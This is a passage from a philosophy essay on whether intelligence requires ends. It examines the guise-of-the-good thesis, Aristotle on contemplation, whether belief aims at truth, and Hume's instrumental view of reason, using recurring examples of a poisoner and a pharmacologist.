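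MacIntyre's chess player is harder to describe in this way. Before she learned the game, she lacked the training to picture its pleasures fully, so it would be odd to say that she already cared about them. She seems to have gained a new end. But she gained it by playing, not by drawing a conclusion from premises, so a Humean can say that training gave her a new desire and that she now reasons from it.

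Brewer would say that the chess player has learned to appreciate something good, and that this is a kind of understanding. Wiggins similarly takes Aristotle to hold that we wish for something "because we think it good", rather than thinking it good because we wish for it. If that is right, experience can give people not only new desires but also reasons for new ends. But this requires that people can be right or wrong about what is good, and a Humean can deny that while accepting every fact about the chess player.

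Whether reasoning can lead the poisoner to reject the killing depends on what else he wants. If he loves a sister who would be horrified by it, he may conclude that the killing doesn't fit the life he wants to lead. If all his ends favour the killing, making them more specific will only give him a more detailed plan.

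## Whether all desire aims at an apparent good

If Wiggins is right about Aristotle, people wish for things because they think them good. Many philosophers have held the more general view that nobody wants anything without seeing some good in it. On this view, even a poisoner sees some good in the killing, such as the victim's money or the satisfaction of revenge. Philosophers call this thesis "the guise of the good" because it says that what people want appears good to them even when it is bad.

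Defenders state the thesis in different ways, but according to Orsi's survey *The Guise of the Good*, they mostly agree that "good" stands in for more specific merits, such as being pleasant, useful, fair or the lesser of two evils. They don't mean that everyone has a single master desire for goodness, the way psychological hedonists think everyone ultimately wants pleasure. The person who wants something also has to see its merit. A woman may drink a tea that lowers her blood pressure, but she doesn't drink it under the guise of something healthy if she has never heard of this effect. The thesis is about what wanting is, so it would not be enough to make it true if most people usually saw some good in what they wanted.

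One disagreement is about which states of mind the thesis covers. Tenenbaum, in a handbook article also called *The Guise of the Good*, starts from the claim that whenever people do something intentionally, they take doing it to be good. Joseph Raz likewise applies the thesis to intentions, whereas others extend it to every desire. The narrower version allows a dieter to crave a cake in which she sees nothing good, provided she doesn't eat it. Alex Gregory thinks it makes little sense to leave desires out. If people's views about what is good limit what they intend, he argues, this is presumably because those views already limit the desires behind their intentions.

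Philosophers also disagree about what it is to "see" something as good. Raz thinks that people who act intentionally believe there is some good in what they do. Others think that the action need only appear good, as a stick half in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Tenenbaum similarly distinguishes thinking a thought that contains the idea of good from having an attitude that treats its object as good. Anyone who believes that it is raining takes this to be true without needing a second belief about truth. In the same way, wanting to swim might be a way of taking swimming to be good, even for someone who never thinks "swimming is good".

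### From Aristotle to Kant

The usual starting point is Aristotle's remark in *De Anima* III.10 that the object of desire is a real or apparent good. Medieval philosophers condensed the idea into a Latin maxim, that whatever people desire they desire under the guise of the good. Aquinas argued for it on the grounds that every inclination is towards something that suits the thing that has it. A plant's inclinations come from its nature alone, but those of animals and people depend on how they apprehend things. The will can therefore pursue something that is not good "in very truth", as long as the person apprehends it as good.

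Philosophers have long disputed the maxim. Orsi (2023), in a history of the doctrine, devotes a chapter to the period from 1300 to 1600, when some philosophers doubted it and others reaffirmed it. Thomas Hobbes later reversed the explanation, arguing that people call things good because they want them, which makes the maxim true but trivial. Hume thought that a passion does not represent anything, so it could not represent its object as good. According to Tenenbaum, Kant called the maxim an "old formula of the schools" and considered it certain, at least for people whose will is guided by reason.

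### Anscombe's saucer of mud

Anscombe revived the idea in *Intention*. She imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. We understand him if he wants it for a face mask, or because the smell reminds him of a river he played in as a boy, but not if he says he simply wants it, has no use for it and sees nothing pleasant or interesting about it. She thinks we can go on asking "What do you want that for?" until he gives a "desirability characterisation", a description that shows what is desirable about the thing.

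Tenenbaum illustrates this with someone who is pumping water. If she says she wants the water to go a mile further south, we still want to know why, but if she says it will reach children who have no clean water, we don't need to ask further.

*On Desiring the Desirable* quotes Anscombe's view that people must see what they want "under the aspect of some good". This must be "one of the many forms of good", but they may be wrong to think that the thing has it. A poisoner who kills for an inheritance meets the condition even if the victim has left everything to charity.

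Anscombe compares the relation between wanting and the good to that between judgement and truth. To judge that it is raining is to judge it true that it is raining, even if the judgement is in fact false. Similarly, she thinks, good is the object of wanting, though people often want things that are bad. The comparison explains how seeing some good in a thing could be part of what it is to want it, even when the thing is terrible.

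The mud example is good evidence that we cannot understand a desire until we know what the person sees in its object, but weaker evidence that the man does not want the mud. He might pay for it, guard it and be upset when someone washes the saucer. A critic could say that he has a desire but no reason for it, rather like Warren Quinn's man with a bare urge to turn on radios. Boyle and Lavin (2010), in *Goodness and Desire*, accept the thesis but think that examples can't settle the matter, because people's reactions to them may show only how English speakers use the words "desire" and "good". They try to derive the thesis from an account of what action is.

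### An argument from the nature of action

Boyle and Lavin say that most of the thesis's opponents rely on a causal theory of action. On this theory, to raise an arm intentionally is just for the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief, to cause the arm to go up. It is hard to see why the desire must present anything as good, since a desire for something worthless could move the arm just as well.

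Boyle and Lavin object that this theory relies on the idea it is supposed to explain. Suppose a man wants to go to the shop and a powerful wind blows him there. He hasn't done what he wanted, which was to get there by his own action. We therefore can't say what he wants without mentioning intentional action, so we can't explain intentional action as movement caused by such wants. This is a good objection to theories that try to define action in simpler terms, but it doesn't affect theories on which actions have mental causes and can't be defined that way.

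Their own account goes roughly as follows:

1. To act for an end is to do one thing because one is doing something larger, of which it is a part or a means. A cat crouches because it is stalking a bird.
2. Explanations of this kind apply only to things with a certain sort of nature, or "form", which includes general ends and the powers to pursue them.
3. A thing's form sets a standard for how well it is doing. A rosebush that never flowers is doing badly.
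4. Rational agents know why they are doing what they do, and their accepting the explanation is part of what makes it true. They therefore need grounds for accepting it, and these grounds must be related to the general ends of their form.
5. So rational agents act on a conception, at least an implicit one, of what is good.

The first step is to distinguish living things from the weather. Rain falls past the treetops on its way to the ground, but it doesn't do so in order to reach the ground.

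The second step addresses an old puzzle about how an end that does not yet exist can explain what is happening now. Boyle and Lavin say a thing can be heading for a result it never reaches, because it has tendencies that take effect if nothing interferes. What counts as interference depends on the kind of thing it is. In living things, these tendencies also support one another. Eating helps an animal heal its injuries, and healing allows it to look for food. Reaching its ends helps keep alive an animal that pursues them, so its movement towards them is no accident.

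The fourth step is about self-knowledge. A man who mixes eggs and flour with no idea that he is baking a cake isn't mixing them in order to bake one. He can't discover this purpose by watching his hands, because he doesn't have it until he adopts it. To adopt it, he needs some reason to bake.

Boyle and Lavin say their argument is not decisive at several points. Its first two steps make a reasonable case that anything that acts has ends. Glassen's objection to the function argument applies to the third step, since a male spider can meet the standard of his kind by mating and die as a result. Boyle and Lavin answer that nothing can give up the ends of its form without ceasing to exist, but this seems false of people, who can decide never to have children. They allow that people can question any particular good. Callicles, a character in Plato, rejects justice as slavish, but he appeals to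 other goods, courage and freedom, to do so.

Most of the difficulty is in the fourth step. As Boyle and Lavin recognise, even if every explanation of an action presupposes facts about what is good for a certain kind of creature, someone could know the explanation without having any opinion about those facts. They add that rational agents must be able to ask what counts in favour of an action, and that "good" names whatever makes a consideration relevant to that question. This is plausible, but it doesn't depend on the claims about rosebushes and cats, since someone who had never thought about the forms of living things could agree that agents ask for reasons. The fourth step also faces Kieran Setiya's objection that people can act for reasons they don't think are good.

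### Urges that people disown

Gary Watson describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. He thinks the mother wants to drown her child without placing any value on the drowning, not even a small value outweighed by the value she places on the child's life.

Defenders could say that the mother really wants relief, which is a good thing to want. Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad Under the Guise of the Good*, thinks that desires are evaluative but rejects this answer because it changes the example. She is tempted to drown the baby, and someone who merely wanted quiet would not be so disturbed by the thought.

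Boyle and Lavin, like Tenenbaum, reply that desires are like perceptual appearances. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you measure them. Drowning the child might similarly appear good to the mother while she believes that nothing about it is good. Boyle and Lavin compare this to a mutiny, in which passion presents an action as desirable and reason denies that it is. They argue that mutiny can't be the normal state of a rational agent, because people whose reflection hardly ever determined what they did would not have practical reason.

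Tenenbaum extends the reply to a player who gives in and hits his opponent. On this view, the player would be acting on an appearance he has already rejected, much as people sometimes go on believing a story after learning that the evidence for it is worthless.

Watson's cases therefore refute the view that people *believe* that everything they want is good, but not the view that it appears good to them. But "appears good" might just mean "attracts". When one line looks longer than the other, I can say what seems to be the case, namely that it is longer, but the mother may be able to say only that she felt an impulse and that it horrified her. Defenders of the second view need some sign, other than her desire, that the drowning appeared good to her.

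### Spite

In "Desiring the Bad" (1979), Michael Stocker argued that harm itself can attract people. A rejected lover thinks that if he can't have the woman he loves, no one will. Someone whose whole day has gone badly decides to complete it by ruining the little he has accomplished. Stocker sees no reason to suppose that these people think the damage is good or expect anything good to come of it.

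Boyle and Lavin reply to Stocker that the lover wants to get even, which looks like a crude form of justice, even if he sees nothing good in the harm he causes. This is convincing about the lover and about much ordinary spite. It is less convincing about the bad day, because there is nobody to get even with. Boyle and Lavin suggest that people in this mood act out a fantasy of revenge on the day itself. They also think it implausible that any sadist wants to do harm without also wanting pleasure, power or something else from it. That may be true of most sadists, but it is a guess about human psychology, and the thesis is supposed to hold for every possible desire.

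### Does desire aim at the good as belief aims at truth?

In another article called *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) criticises the comparison with truth. A man who fantasises about being rich pictures this as true, but he doesn't believe it. Belief, unlike fantasy, aims at the truth in the sense that people's minds are set up to keep or drop a belief according to the evidence.

Velleman says that to want something is to regard it as something to be brought about, as people also do when they wish or hope for it. He thinks desire differs from wishing and hoping because it aims at what is *attainable*. I can wish that I had been born in another century, but I can't want this in the way that I want lunch. There is no similar evidence that people stop wanting things that turn out not to be good. Velleman compares two lists headed "Things to buy". One contains what the household needs,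 and someone wrote the other for fun while waiting for the lottery results. Only the first is a guide to what to buy, and a desire is no more a judgement of value than the second list is.

Velleman thinks that people in silly or self-destructive moods want things under the description "bad". If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at truth, this would be impossible, just as nobody can believe the sentence "I am five inches taller than I really am", because it is obviously false.

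Tenenbaum answers the test well by comparing intention with belief, and desire with how things look. A stick can look bent to someone who knows it is straight, so wanting something one knows is bad may be no stranger than seeing an illusion. But this does not show that desires are appearances *of the good*, since something might strike a person as something to be done without striking her as worth doing. And if intention is the counterpart of belief, it should be impossible for a person to decide to do something she sees as wholly worthless.

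Velleman thinks people can do this too. He imagines himself in despair after a terrible disappointment, keeping the shades drawn, refusing all invitations and smashing crockery. He smashes it because doing so is worthless, which makes sense to him given his mood. He is not trying to feel better, since that strikes him as ridiculous, and if smashing things seemed good even for a person in despair, he would make a point of not doing it.

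Tenenbaum says of similar outbursts that a person can see some good in the smashing and none in the broken pieces. But Velleman describes a man in despair who sees no good in either, so a defender of the thesis has to deny that such a man is possible. It would be easier to weaken the thesis. Tenenbaum mentions that one could state it in terms of reasons or of what is fitting, and Gregory defends a version about reasons. Velleman's man would satisfy that version, because his action makes sense to him. But an action can make sense to someone who sees nothing good about it, so the weaker thesis does not support the claim that all desire aims at an apparent good.

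### Reasons without approval

Setiya's example is a father who flees a burning house without warning or rescuing his family. He can consistently say that the danger is his reason for running and that it isn't a good reason. Setiya argues that acting for a reason requires knowing what explains one's action, and that people can know this without approving of it. If so, the guise of the good adds an unnecessary condition to an account of action.

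The example is weaker than the general argument. The father surely sees something good in staying alive, and he denies only that this justifies leaving the others. So he is a counterexample only to versions of the thesis under which people must think their actions are justified.

Tenenbaum answers the general argument by distinguishing what others can say about me from what I can decide for myself. You can truly say that I believe in ghosts on worthless evidence. But I can't normally form a belief on evidence I consider worthless, and perhaps I can't decide to act on a consideration that I think counts for nothing. Boyle and Lavin's point about self-knowledge supports him, because the father makes the explanation true by running for that reason, rather than merely observing that it is true. Still, Tenenbaum's answer assumes that a reason must seem good to the person acting on it, much as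 evidence must seem sound to the person relying on it. Setiya and Velleman deny this about reasons for acting. The comparison with belief shows that Setiya has not yet proved the condition unnecessary, but not that it is necessary.

### Milton's Satan

In *Paradise Lost*, Satan responds to his defeat by saying "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe thinks we can ask him what is good about evil, and he might answer that goodness is slavish and inglorious and that he keeps his liberty by rejecting it. Velleman complains that this makes him "a rather sappy Satan" who pursues liberty and glory like any other misguided idealist, whereas the real Satan wants what he correctly thinks is unworthy of wanting.

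Tenenbaum points out that Milton's Satan shows no interest in foul food, badly played music or boring activities, which should attract him if badness as such did. This strongly suggests that Anscombe is right about Satan, who seems interested in defying God rather than in badness generally. But the apparent-good claim is about every possible intelligent being, and another devil might be attracted to badness of every kind.

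Other defenders allow exceptions. Raz thinks perverse agents are intelligible but do not act for reasons. Orsi also discusses the proposal that the guise of the good is like the statement that birds lay eggs, which is true even though many birds never lay any. The thesis would then survive the example of Satan, but it could not support the apparent-good claim, which a single possible exception refutes.

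### Toddlers and cats

Velleman also objects that young children want things long before they have any concept of what is worth wanting. Adults seem to teach them this concept by correcting desires they already have.

Hawkins tries to explain how a toddler could want something under the guise of the good without having the concept "good". In experiments, babies looked surprised when one solid object seemed to pass through another, though many philosophers would hesitate to say that babies have the concept of a physical object. Babies seem to perceive the world as divided into objects before they can think about objects. Hawkins suggests that feelings may be structured in a similar way early on. When a toddler sees a chocolate bar, reaching for it may simply feel like the right response. Hawkins calls such experiences "evaluative impressions" and thinks the concept of good may develop from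 them. Newborns would not have them, because they can't yet pick out an object and focus on it.

If the proposal is true, it answers Velleman's objection. But the experiments were about perception, so they are not direct evidence that feelings work in the same way. A simpler hypothesis is that the chocolate attracts the child and nothing about this attraction feels right or wrong.

Boyle and Lavin make a sharper division between rational agents and animals. An animal, they say, apprehends things that are good for it, but does not apprehend *that* they are good. A cat sees a mouse and wants it, and the mouse is good for the cat, but the cat has no view about whether it is good. Unreflective people are different, because they can recognise what would count as a reason for doing something even if they have never thought about goodness in the abstract.

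### From desire to intelligence

Even if the guise of the good is true of all desire, it does not mention intelligence. To reach the apparent-good claim, we need another premise:

1. Whatever is intelligent wants and pursues something.
2. Whatever wants something takes it to be good.
3. So whatever is intelligent pursues something that it takes to be good.

None of the arguments for the guise of the good supports the first premise, which is a version of the some-end claim. Anscombe asks what wanting something involves, and Boyle and Lavin ask what acting involves, so neither question is about a thinker who doesn't want or do anything.

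Cats and toddlers want and pursue things, so they satisfy the first premise, but they probably don't take what they want to be good. If they are intelligent, as most people would say, the apparent-good claim can hold only in a weak sense, such as the one Hawkins's proposal suggests, where something seems good to a creature if going after it feels right. Cats may have such feelings, but the claim would then add very little to the observation that animals feel drawn to what they pursue. The alternative is to restrict the claim to beings that can ask what reasons there are to do something. This version is easier to defend, but it is about rational agency, not intelligence in general.

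The pharmacologist who wants nothing raises the opposite problem. Such a person is a counterexample to the first premise, unless working out what a drug does is already a way of pursuing something, such as the truth. The second premise is unaffected, because it applies only to desires and this pharmacologist has none.

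## Whether theoretical thinking has an end

A pharmacologist who wants nothing can still draw conclusions about drugs. The case for intelligence without practical ends extends this point to a whole mind that notices things, works out what follows from them, and understands why they are so, but never acts. If such a mind could explain the tides and prove hard theorems, it would be odd to call it unintelligent just because it had no plans.

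In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, X.8, Aristotle asks what sort of actions we should attribute to the gods. He says it would be absurd to picture them making contracts and returning deposits, and they have no dangers to face bravely. If we take away acting and making, only contemplation is left. So the gods have no practical ends, yet he thinks their lives are the happiest of all. Aristotle therefore did not think an intellect must have practical ends.

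But the gods may still have an end, because contemplation could be one. If theoretical thinking always pursues something, most obviously truth, the gods would not be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires some end.

### Truth as the good of thought

Aristotle says in *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.2 that in contemplative thought "the good and the bad state are truth and falsity respectively", because truth is the work (*ergon*) of everything intellectual.

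Romp (2024), in *Practical Contemplation and Happiness in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, concludes that the work of the intellect, for Aristotle, is actively thinking about something one knows. Romp rules out merely possessing truths because a thing's work is usually an activity, as in the function argument. Romp also rules out looking for truths, since someone with an intellectual virtue already knows them. One of Aristotle's favourite examples is that the planets' closeness to the earth explains why they do not twinkle. A person who contemplates this keeps in mind how the closeness explains the steady light, rather than just repeating that it does.

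If Romp is right, theoretical thought at its best is the contemplation of what one already knows. An astronomer who wonders why planets don't twinkle is still seeking the answer, and can contemplate it only once she has it. Contemplation could still be an end in itself, as playing the flute can be. But in VI.2 Aristotle only gives contemplative thought an internal standard of good and bad, and doesn't say whether the thinker wants to meet it.

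In X.7, Aristotle appeals to what people want when he argues that contemplation is the highest activity. He says it exercises the best thing in us on the best objects of knowledge. It is also wonderfully pleasant, and people can keep it up longer than anything else they do. A wise person can contemplate alone, though perhaps better with colleagues, while a just person needs others to treat justly. Contemplation alone seems to be "loved for its own sake", because it produces nothing beyond itself, while we usually gain something from practical activities besides the action.

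These are good reasons for a person to adopt contemplation as a final end, but they don't show that everyone who contemplates has adopted it. The pharmacologist might understand foxglove perfectly without valuing that understanding for its own sake.

### Is contemplation the whole of flourishing?

Aristotle calls contemplation "complete happiness", yet he spends most of the *Ethics* on courage, justice, friendship and practical wisdom. Interpreters disagree about whether these are part of flourishing or only accompany it.

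J. L. Ackrill thought that everything worth having for itself belongs to flourishing by definition. *The Necessity of Practical Wisdom* (Fuentes, 2025) explains his argument that *eudaimonia* means the most desirable and complete life. If courage were worth having for itself but lay outside flourishing, then flourishing plus courage would be better than flourishing alone, which is impossible. Fuentes objects that Aristotle calls complete happiness a contemplative activity in X.7, and that his purpose in the *Ethics* is to make people good, not to define a word. The remark in X.7 is a serious problem for Ackrill, but the point about purpose is less serious because a practical book can contain definitions.

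Richard Kraut holds that flourishing is contemplation alone, and that the virtues of character are worth choosing for themselves but belong to a different, second-best life. This fits the opening of X.8, where Aristotle says that a life of the other virtues is happy "in a secondary degree". Fuentes objects that Kraut's reading leaves some goods outside flourishing, although Book I treats flourishing as the end to which all other goods contribute.

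According to Fuentes, John Cooper holds that practical wisdom gives a thinker the means to contemplate, such as money, a house, leisure and peace. This makes practical wisdom only an instrument, but Aristotle also says that good action is its own end, so Cooper accepts that the text may be inconsistent.

Fuentes tries to avoid the inconsistency by making practical wisdom a necessary stage in becoming theoretically wise, much as a person must grasp some rules of algebra before solving equations. Practical wisdom helps partly by training our pleasures, since a student who can't resist wine may never finish learning geometry. Fuentes relies mainly on Aristotle's remark in Book VI that practical wisdom no more rules over theoretical wisdom than medicine rules over health. Aristotle adds that practical wisdom does not use theoretical wisdom but provides for its coming into being.

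The comparison with medicine supports only part of this. Medicine makes many people healthy, but many others are healthy without it. Aristotle also credits Thales and Anaxagoras with theoretical wisdom only, which is awkward for Fuentes too.

Romp's solution is to broaden what counts as contemplation. At the start of Book VI, Aristotle uses a single verb, "contemplate", for what both the theoretical and the practical parts of the intellect do. Romp argues that a man who lends a friend money, and has in mind why doing so is good, is contemplating in a practical way. This explains how a statesman with no time for astronomy can be happy. It fits less easily with X.7, where Aristotle contrasts contemplation with politics on the grounds that politics seeks something beyond political action.

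This dispute matters less to whether intelligence requires ends than one might expect. Aristotle says in X.8 that human beings need food, health and other care because our nature is not self-sufficient for contemplation. The gods have no such needs, yet they contemplate. So even if a contemplative life takes a good deal of practical wisdom, it does so because human beings have these needs.

### Does belief aim at truth?

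Modern philosophers have asked whether every belief aims at truth, including ordinary beliefs about the weather. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "belief aims at truth" in 1973 as a label for several features of belief, including that to believe something is to believe that it is true.

Williams used the idea that belief aims at truth to explain why people can't believe things at will. Even if believing you were a foot taller would make you more confident, you couldn't believe it just by deciding to, though you could imagine it. He argued that if you could knowingly adopt a belief without regard to its truth, it is unclear how you could think of it as a belief, "something purporting to represent the truth".

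The claim that belief aims at truth may require more than a standard of correctness, as Owens (2003) shows in *Does belief have an aim?* A false assertion is incorrect, just as a false belief is, but liars make false assertions on purpose. People can therefore violate a standard deliberately, but they cannot deliberately miss a goal while still pursuing it. Someone who threw the ball into the stands for a million dollars would no longer be shooting at the goal. If everyone who believes anything has truth as a goal, we can explain in the same way why nobody manages to believe at will.

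Velleman does treat truth as a goal. On his account, to believe something is to regard it as true with the aim of thereby accepting a truth. Sometimes the aim is the person's own, as when a juror tries to settle whether a witness lied. At other times, mental mechanisms serve that aim more or less automatically, without the person intending anything.

Wedgwood takes talk of belief's aim as a metaphor for the standard that makes a belief correct or incorrect. He compares this standard to the rules of chess, which apply to every move whatever the player cares about. In *The Right Thing to Believe* (2013), he extends the standard to partial beliefs, such as being fairly confident that it will rain.

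Wedgwood's version needs another explanation of why people can't believe at will, and Nishi Shah has offered one. Someone who asks whether to believe that it is raining answers by finding out whether it is raining. Shah argues that this is because the concept of belief includes the norm of truth, so anyone who asks the question using that concept will consider only the evidence. Wishful thinking remains possible because people often form beliefs without asking. Critics reply that recognising a norm does not usually affect people so reliably, since drivers who know the speed limit still exceed it. The objection is fair, but it would support the view that truth is the goal of belief only if believing were like pursuing a goal in other ways.

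### Believing and guessing

Owens tests whether belief aims at truth by comparing it with guessing, which clearly does. On his definition, an attitude aims at truth if the person who takes it intends to take it only if its content is true. Guessing fits this definition because a contestant who isn't trying to be right isn't guessing.

Suppose a quiz master offers a contestant a million dollars for giving the world's population to within ten million. She has very little idea, but she loses nothing by guessing, so it is sensible for her to guess, though not to *believe* the number she guesses.

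Owens finds it wildly implausible that the difference is that believers care more about avoiding error. No sane person would rather avoid a false belief about population figures than have even a 0.1 per cent chance of a million dollars, yet a rational person still withholds belief. It is also hard to count only intellectual goals, such as avoiding error and having views on many subjects, because how much a subject matters to someone depends partly on practical concerns. And if all other goals are irrelevant to belief, it is mysterious why norms of evidence should have authority over people who have those goals, which is one of the things the aim was supposed to explain.

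The contestant can also control her guess in a way that she can't control her beliefs. She can decide to guess because time is running out, but the deadline won't make her believe an answer.

Shah and Velleman reply that guessing is an act and belief is a state, so we should expect people to have less direct control over belief. That may explain the deadline, but not why the prize counts in favour of guessing and not of believing. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen argues, most recently in *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again*, that people do weigh the aim of belief against other aims if we consider a wider range of situations. A busy juror, for instance, may decide that a minor point is not worth another hour's thought. But the juror is weighing whether to keep inquiring, which is different from weighing whether to hold a belief. Owens points out that people can stop inquiring without forming a belief,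 out of boredom, and can continue after forming one, to convince somebody else.

### Why an aim at truth would come too late

Vermaire (2024), in *Judgment's aimless heart*, offers a more basic reason to doubt that thinkers aim at truth when they draw conclusions. His friend Winifred remembers that it is Sunday and that the local shops don't sell liquor on Sundays, and infers that she can't buy gin today. Could she have made this inference *in order to* believe the truth? Vermaire argues that she could not:

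1. To do one thing in order to achieve another, a rational person must act partly because she regards the one as a means to the other.
2. So Winifred would have to regard believing that she can't buy gin as a means to believing the truth.
3. But she has no such view until she has concluded that she can't buy gin.
4. So her aim at truth can't guide her to that conclusion.

It doesn't help to say she already believed that believing this conclusion would be a way to believe the truth. We can ask whether she also formed that earlier belief in order to believe the truth. At some point she has to take a step without being guided by an aim at truth. The same problem arises if she relies on a general rule of logic, because she still has to see that the rule leads to this conclusion.

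*A limitation on agency in judgment* (2022) makes a related objection. If judging were an act aimed at being right, evidence could support a judgement only indirectly, by showing that the act would achieve its aim. But the Sunday closing seems to bear directly on whether Winifred can buy gin, not on whether an act of judging would succeed.

Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way try to avoid such difficulties by requiring less for an aim. They say that reasoners aim at truth if they are suitably sensitive to it, even if they never think of their reasoning as a means to truth. Vermaire answers that he is disposed to become drowsy when he inhales chloroform but does not aim at drowsiness. Reasoners are more flexible than this, since they give up a rule when they see that it leads to absurdities. But if they give it up because they see where it leads, they have acquired a belief about means after all.

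Vermaire's argument about the aims of persons is persuasive, but it does not apply to biological functions. He allows that judgement might have such a function, as the gallbladder's is to release bile to help digestion. Velleman's automatic mechanisms could therefore still have the function of producing true beliefs. But a mechanism can have an end that the person does not have, since a gallbladder works whether or not the person knows what it does.

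### Evidence about a film's ending

Even if nobody aims at truth when drawing a conclusion, a person's goals might explain why evidence matters. Many philosophers have thought it rational to believe what the evidence supports because doing so is a good means to having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. In 2003, Thomas Kelly attacked this view, known as instrumentalism about epistemic rationality. The Harvard University course handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) sets out his argument and the main replies.

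A person's reasons for believing something do not depend on whether they have the goal of finding out the truth about it. Kelly, for example, has not seen a certain film and would rather not know how it ends. If a friend lets slip that the butler did it, Kelly has a good reason to believe so, even though he hoped to avoid that belief. He does not care whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed or whether a particular street in Bakersfield, California, is one-way, but evidence about either would also give him reasons for belief.

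An instrumentalist can say that Kelly does want the truth about the film but wants the suspense more. This is plausible enough for the film, but Kelly has no rival goal in the case of the street. They can also reply that trivial truths may help a person reach important ones. Some do, as when a driver in Bakersfield needs to turn left, but it would be remarkable if every piece of evidence about every street served one of Kelly's goals.

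Instrumentalists can also appeal to the aim of belief. If beliefs aim at truth, perhaps anyone with a belief about the street thereby acquires the goal of being right about it. Kelly thinks this is like arguing that, because hearts have the aim of pumping blood, everyone with a heart has that goal. Besides, evidence can give a reason to someone who has not yet formed any belief.

The most promising reply drops the requirement that the person has truth as a goal. We can assess how well a way of forming beliefs would serve that goal, just as we can assess how sharp a knife is when nobody wants to cut anything. Kelly answers that this is no longer instrumentalism, since what it is instrumentally rational for a person to do depends on that person's own goals. The handout notes that philosophers now often deny this about instrumental *reasons*, which may depend on what a person has reason to pursue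 rather than on what the person wants. Even so, the revised view no longer implies that a thinker has truth as a goal.

Stephen Grimm raises a difficulty for anyone who explains good belief by the value of truth. Suppose you idly count the specks of dust on your desk, lose your place several times, and conclude that there are eighteen. Your belief is unjustified, but if only interesting truths are valuable, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. The alternative, that every truth about dust is valuable for its own sake, is very implausible. Grimm suggests that we should care about the evidence because other people might need the information. The handout's objection is that this seems to require an absurd duty to preserve anything that might be useful to somebody, including a scrap of paper you were about to crumple up.

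Ernest Sosa answers more simply that we can judge a performance by the values of its own domain without deciding whether those values are worth pursuing. Grimm objects that calling a belief unjustified not only rates a performance but also implies that the person ought to have done better. This may be a good objection to Sosa's account of how we criticise people, but it concerns what people ought to care about, and the count of eighteen can be poor thinking even if nobody ought to care about dust.

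### Choosing what to think about

Truth can therefore be an internal standard of thinking without being a goal of the thinker. This removes one of the main arguments for the some-end claim, that all thinking is a pursuit of truth, and so supports the part of the neutral view of theoretical intelligence which says that a thinker need have no ends. The some-end claim could still be true for another reason, for example if nothing could develop or maintain a capacity for belief without wanting something. The distinction between a standard and a goal doesn't support the true-good claim either, since poisoners can also meet the standard of truth.

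Inquiry, unlike belief, involves doing one thing in order to achieve another, as when someone sends a blood sample to a laboratory or tries to remember the quadratic formula. Vermaire accepts that such activities aim at truth, since a detective who doesn't yet know who the murderer is can still see that a test would help to identify them. Even directing one's attention to a question can be a choice of this kind.

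People usually choose their questions for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence. In Owens's example, only someone interested in whether O. J. Simpson was guilty would bother to read the newspaper reports of his trial and think about them. Owens also argues that interests affect how much evidence makes it reasonable to settle on a belief, because people have limited time and memory, and the risk of error has to be balanced against the disadvantage of having no view. He denies that believers do this balancing themselves, as a contestant does when deciding when to guess, but which policies of belief are reasonable for them still depends on what matters to them.

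So a mind that has to find things out needs ends. The end may be purely theoretical, such as knowing why planets don't twinkle, but pursuing it is still an action, and takes time that could go to something else. Aristotle's gods need no such end because they contemplate without having to investigate anything. Without an end, the pharmacologist can draw conclusions from whatever evidence turns up, but has no reason to test foxglove instead of counting dust. If intelligence includes the ability to inquire, using that ability requires an end, although wanting to poison someone would be as good a reason to study foxglove as wanting to cure them.

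## Reason as an instrument, and whether it can stand alone

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that reason could not fault either the wish to poison someone or the wish to cure them. People can use reason to find out what foxglove does to the heart, but on his view reason cannot make them want the heart to keep beating. Philosophers call this an instrumental view of reason because it treats reason as a tool for reaching ends that come from somewhere else.

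### Hume's two arguments

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. He uses "passion" for desires and aversions as well as for emotions such as anger.

Hume first describes two uses of reason. One is working out relations between ideas, as in mathematics. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer, but only because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. The other is discovering causes and effects. People who expect pain or pleasure from something feel averse or attracted to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever they think will cause or prevent it. Someone who dreads toothache may come to want an appointment with the dentist. They use reason to work out that the dentist can prevent the toothache, but the impulse to go comes from the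 dread. If a person were indifferent to both the cause and the effect, Hume says, it could not matter to them that one produces the other.

Hume infers that reason cannot hold a passion back either. Only an opposing impulse could do that, and anything that could supply one could also move a person to act by itself, which he thinks reason cannot do. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

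People often seem to resist a passion by reasoning, as when a guest thinks of the next morning and refuses more wine. Hume attributes this to what he calls calm passions, such as love of life and kindness to children, which disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. Aristotle had attributed the same sort of refusal to a rational wish, and Hume's account has a weakness similar to Aristotle's. Hume admits that we know calm passions more by their effects than by how they feel, so a critic can object that he assumes one whenever his theory needs it.

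Hume's second argument is that a passion cannot be contrary to reason. Only something that represents the world can conflict with the truth, he says, and a passion represents nothing. Being angry, like being sick or more than five feet tall, does not refer to anything else. People may loosely call a passion unreasonable if it depends on a false belief, like the fear of a burglar who isn't there, or if it leads them to choose means that won't work. But in both cases the fault is in the judgement. Hume concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or to prefer a lesser good for oneself to a greater one while admitting that it is lesser.

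Hume's comparison of anger with height is poor, because people are angry *at* someone and usually *about* something, but he does not really need it. The request "shut the door" is about a door and is still neither true nor false, and a passion might be like that. He does need the premise that reason deals only with truth and falsehood, which he states as a definition in a later section of the *Treatise*, *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. Requests can be silly without being false, and someone who thinks that reason also judges what is worth doing will say that this definition assumes what Hume had to prove.

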